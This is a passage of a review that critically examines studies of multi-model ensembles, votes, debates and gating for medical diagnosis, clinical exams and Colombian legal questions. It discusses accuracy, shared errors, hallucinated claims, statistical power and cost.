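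The choice of peers mattered more than how they collaborated. With three randomly chosen models, the system scored 60.6% on the MMLU-Pro questions, 8 points below the best single model listed. With the three models with the best overall records, it scored 70.4%. Choosing models by department and difficulty raised this to 74.5%. Removing both the confidence ratings and the search for errors lowered the score by about 4 points.

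Bao and colleagues didn't equalize compute between their team and a single model. A team of three needs about nine calls per question: one to classify it, six for each model to answer twice, one to look for errors and one to combine the answers. They did include SelfMoA, the design by Li and colleagues that samples one strong model repeatedly, but it scored only 47.2% on the MMLU-Pro questions, more than 20 points below the best single model in the pool. The model they used for it can't have been a strong one, so sampling the best model several times remains untested.

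### Open diagnoses, and physicians as peers

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied free-text diagnoses, which are harder to count as votes than multiple-choice answers. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. Five models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) each listed five diagnoses for the same cases, in order of probability.

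To combine the lists, a program first has to recognise that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" are the same thing. It looks up each diagnosis in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms and their synonyms. This worked directly for 78% of the models' diagnoses, and the program matched the rest to the entry with the most similar meaning. Each diagnosis d then gets the score

score(d) = Σ w_i/r_i(d)

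where w_i is the weight of model or physician i, based on accuracy on other cases, and r_i(d) is the position of d on that list. A diagnosis that nobody ranked first can win. If three equally weighted models each put a different disease first but all put pulmonary embolism second, pulmonary embolism gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1.

The ensemble of five models was more likely than any single model to include the right diagnosis in its top five, but its first diagnosis was right only about as often as the best single model's. Asking several models therefore helped produce a list for a physician to consider, but not a single answer. The study called each model once and had neither a gate nor a comparison at equal cost.

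Physicians were better peers for a model than other models were, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same first diagnosis more often than a wrong model and a wrong physician did. Adding a single physician improved every model. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking for a further expert opinion only when the first physician disagrees with the models or is unsure, but they didn't test this form of gating.

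### What 25 or 30 questions can't show

Clinical journals also publish much smaller comparisons. In *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models*, Ekingen and Ucdal (2026) asked language models 25 questions about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A vote among GPT-4V, Med-PaLM 2 and BioGPT got 23 right, and ChatGPT-5.2 alone got 24.

The two systems' scores differ by one question. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 99% for the vote and 80% to nearly 100% for the single model. By the paper's calculation, the study had a 15–25% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points. If the true accuracies were 92% and 96%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 550 questions, or fewer with a paired comparison. Even a perfect score on 25 questions is compatible with a true error rate of 11%.

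The sample for judging the vote is even smaller, because all three models agreed on 21 of the 25 questions and combining their answers could have made a difference only on the other four. The paper nevertheless describes the systems as "statistically equivalent" to physicians in one place, although it correctly notes in its methods section that non-significant results are inconclusive. The dates are also confusing, since the paper says that the study took place in November 2025 but that the models answered the questions in January 2025.

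A larger gap can be misleading for other reasons. Ekingen and Ucdal (2026), in *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, combined Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2 with a program that encodes the Tokyo Guidelines, a standard for treating inflammation of the gallbladder. The system answered 29 of 30 questions correctly, while general surgeons averaged 82.3%. The confidence interval for the system's accuracy is still wide, from about 83% to nearly 100%. More importantly, the expert panel based the correct answers on the same guidelines that were built into the system. The test shows that a system with the guidelines follows them more consistently than physicians do. Comparing it with physicians can't show whether the second model contributed anything.

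### Do better answers come with better reasons?

A physician who reads a model's answer usually reads its explanation too, and the explanation can contain false statements even when the answer is right. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, measured both. They compared a single model with three arrangements of several agents:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
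- In the debate, three agents read each other's answers over two rounds, and another agent writes the final answer.
- In the hierarchy, three agents answer, three more improve on those answers, and one combines them.

Each team consisted of copies of one model with different instructions. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without extended reasoning. Each system did three tasks of 200 items: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding statements in discharge summaries that the hospital record doesn't support. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into individual claims and checked them against the patient's documents or, for the exam questions, against a human-written explanation and medical textbooks.

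Teams had higher task scores than a single agent in 23 of 36 comparisons, which covered three team arrangements, four models and three tasks. This is limited evidence that teams do better, since 36 coin tosses would produce at least 23 heads about one time in 15, and the comparisons aren't independent. Some of the gains are also small. DeepSeek's best team raised its accuracy on the exam questions from 87.5% to 89.5%, a gain of four questions.

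The share of false or unsupported claims changed clearly in 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. With 36 tests, chance alone would produce about two such results, so most of the 12 are probably real. But the changes were small compared with the differences between models. On the exam questions, 15.3% of the claims by a single GPT-5.4-mini agent were false or unsupported, compared with 29.7% for Llama. No arrangement changed either figure by more than about 5 percentage points.

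More accurate models tended to make fewer false claims, but this pattern did not hold across different arrangements of the same model. An accuracy gain from collaboration is therefore not evidence that the explanations improved. For DeepSeek, the panel slightly reduced the share of claims that a reference contradicted, from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that no reference could confirm from 14.7% to 17.4%.

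### Adding agents or replacing the final model

When Jang and colleagues increased the teams from three agents to seven in 12 settings, the share of false or unsupported claims never changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Replacing the model in the final role had a much larger effect. For the hierarchical arrangement, the table shows the share of claims in the exam explanations that a reference contradicted.

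| Model that wrote the proposals | Final model: GPT-5.4-mini | Final: DeepSeek | Final: Qwen3-32B | Final: Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

With Llama in every role, 14.8% of claims were wrong. Using GPT-5.4-mini in the final role reduced this to 4.4%. Using it to write the proposals instead, with Llama as the final model, worked at least as well, at 3.1%. However, a single GPT-5.4-mini agent got 4.2% of claims wrong, so most of these mixed teams were only about as accurate as their strongest member alone.

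Jang and colleagues suggest that collaboration helps a model that can correct itself. They showed each model the errors in its own explanation and asked it to answer again. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%, and DeepSeek and Qwen also reduced theirs. Llama showed no measurable improvement, and it introduced new contradictions between its own claims at about twice the rate of the others. These results are consistent with the suggestion, but four models are too few to establish the cause. The experiment also gave the models their errors, which collaborating models would have to find themselves.

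Two of the researchers labelled samples of claims by hand and agreed on only 64% of the factual ones. The judging model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the judge, but the low agreement between the researchers shows that the categories are blurred. A claim that no reference confirms may still be true, so the figures for unsupported claims are upper limits. The study had no gate and no comparison at equal cost. It also didn't mix models, apart from the experiment in the table, so it can't show how peer models from different developers would affect an explanation.

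### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The most detailed legal evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested fifteen models without internet access. Students and lawyers wrote the 1,042 questions, which covered ten areas of law, and legal experts reviewed them. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

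| Method | Right out of 305 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 227 | 74.6% |
| Vote among all 15 | 257 | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 276 | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 300 | 98.4% |

The vote beat the average model by almost 10 points but got 19 fewer questions right than Gemini, at many times the cost. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed, because agreement is automatic in those cases.

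They conclude that better reliability must come from better models or from access to legal sources, "not from consensus". This goes further than their experiment supports. They didn't test a gate, and the only voting rule they tested was an equal vote among models of very unequal strength, in which Command R counted as much as Gemini. A weighted vote, or a vote among the four models that scored above 85%, might have done better.

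The 98.4% figure is a poor estimate of the accuracy that a realistic rule for combining the models' answers could achieve. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so a high figure is almost guaranteed with this many models. It is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answer.

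Gemini's errors are a better guide to how much a gate could help. Gemini got 29 questions wrong, and on five of those every other model was wrong too. Peers could therefore correct at most 24 of its answers, and they could spoil the 276 it got right. Even a perfect gate with a perfect way of combining answers would add less than 8 percentage points. Some of the questions also had defects that no peer could overcome. Several of the hardest depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and one had an answer option in which the same percentage was "thirty" in words but 10 in figures.

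The free-text questions leave more room for improvement. Manrique and colleagues scored 737 written answers per model from 0 to 1 for how closely they agreed factually with an expert's answer. No model's average score exceeded 0.451, though the scoring seems harsh. Human experts graded a sample and considered 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer. Of the 5,140 numbered legal provisions that the models cited, only 53.2% were correct, while 45.2% were real but didn't support the claim and 1.6% didn't exist. GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time, and the worst model 23.1%.

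A gate for such answers would need a signal that predicts correctness. Whether an answer addressed the question was almost no help, since its correlation with correctness was 0.08 over 11,055 answers. Checking each citation against a legal database would target the most dangerous errors directly and wouldn't require consulting another model.

There is little evidence from other areas of law. Parulekar and colleagues used US tax questions to test ways of combining answers, not to test a gate.

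### How do single models score now?

Many of the medical results come from models that were small or already old when they were tested. The table compares the systems' scores with those of single models that the Charité researchers tested on MedMCQA.

| System | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Synergy (four 13-billion-parameter models) | 38.1% | 38.0% |
| CURE (three open models) | 74.1% | 78.0% |
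| iMAD (copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 82.0% | not tested |
| EMRC (teams from 13 open models) | 83.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o alone | not tested | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | not tested | 88.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | not tested | 91.1% |

The questions weren't the same, so small differences mean nothing, but the gap between 78.0% and 91.1% is large. GPT-4o also got 89% of US licensing questions right in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues, and models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since been released. A hospital that is allowed to send questions to a commercial provider could probably prevent more errors by using a better model than by having a weak one consult others. Some hospitals must keep patient data on their own machines, and for them a team of open models like EMRC's may still be attractive.

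Consultation is also harder to justify when the primary model is stronger. Without a gate, peers can change any of its right answers. By the condition given earlier, the required ratio of repair rate to spoil rate therefore rises with the primary model's accuracy. For the best model in LLM-Synergy on MedMCQA, with 32% accuracy, the required ratio is 0.47, so peers could spoil right answers at twice the rate at which they repair wrong ones and still help. The required ratio is 3.8 for the best listed model in EMRC on MedQA and 10.2 for GPT-5 on MedMCQA. Gains from combining weak models therefore don't necessarily carry over to strong ones. A gate matters more as models improve because it prevents peers from changing most of the right answers.

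Harder questions leave more room for improvement. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* compares single reasoning models with multi-agent systems on ten sets of medical questions. It reports that o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still struggled with clinical problems that take several steps, though these are also older models.

### What exam questions leave out

Exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them and have one best answer, unlike real patients' cases. *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* points out that exams don't capture ambiguity, missing information or the need to follow a patient over time. It also notes that the advantage of multi-agent systems varies between tasks and models.

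Consulting other models can't resolve uncertainty caused by missing information. In the lithium example, the question states that the patient takes lithium. If the referral letter had left this out, every model might be unsure what caused his confusion, and consulting three more would produce three more guesses. The right response would be to ask what else he takes. Multiple-choice tests never reward that response, so tuning a system on them doesn't teach it to ask.

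The written cases in the study by Zöller and colleagues are closer to practice, because the models had to name the disease themselves. But editors approved the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded routine and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues consider their measured gains an upper bound on what clinicians would see. They excluded cases with images and didn't examine which treatments would follow from each diagnosis. Jang and colleagues used discharge notes from real hospital records, but someone had already selected the relevant notes and written a question with a known answer.

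Answer options also make models look more reliable than they are. In the Colombian test, multiple-choice accuracy ranked the models almost exactly as their free-text scores did, so it is an easy way to choose between them, but it is a poor guide to how often a lawyer could rely on what they write. GLM 5.2 answered 85.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 0.389 on free text. A gate that counts matching letters would have to be redesigned for free-text answers and given a new threshold, so its exam results don't show how well it would perform on them.

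Accuracy also counts every error equally. A system that corrects ten mistakes about anatomy and introduces five about drug doses gains five points on a test of 100 questions, but a hospital would be right to reject it. None of these studies weighted errors by the harm they could do or measured whether the system changed what physicians or lawyers decided. The physician trial with GPT-4o showed that wrong recommendations can do considerable damage, and a recommendation might be even harder to question when several models give it.
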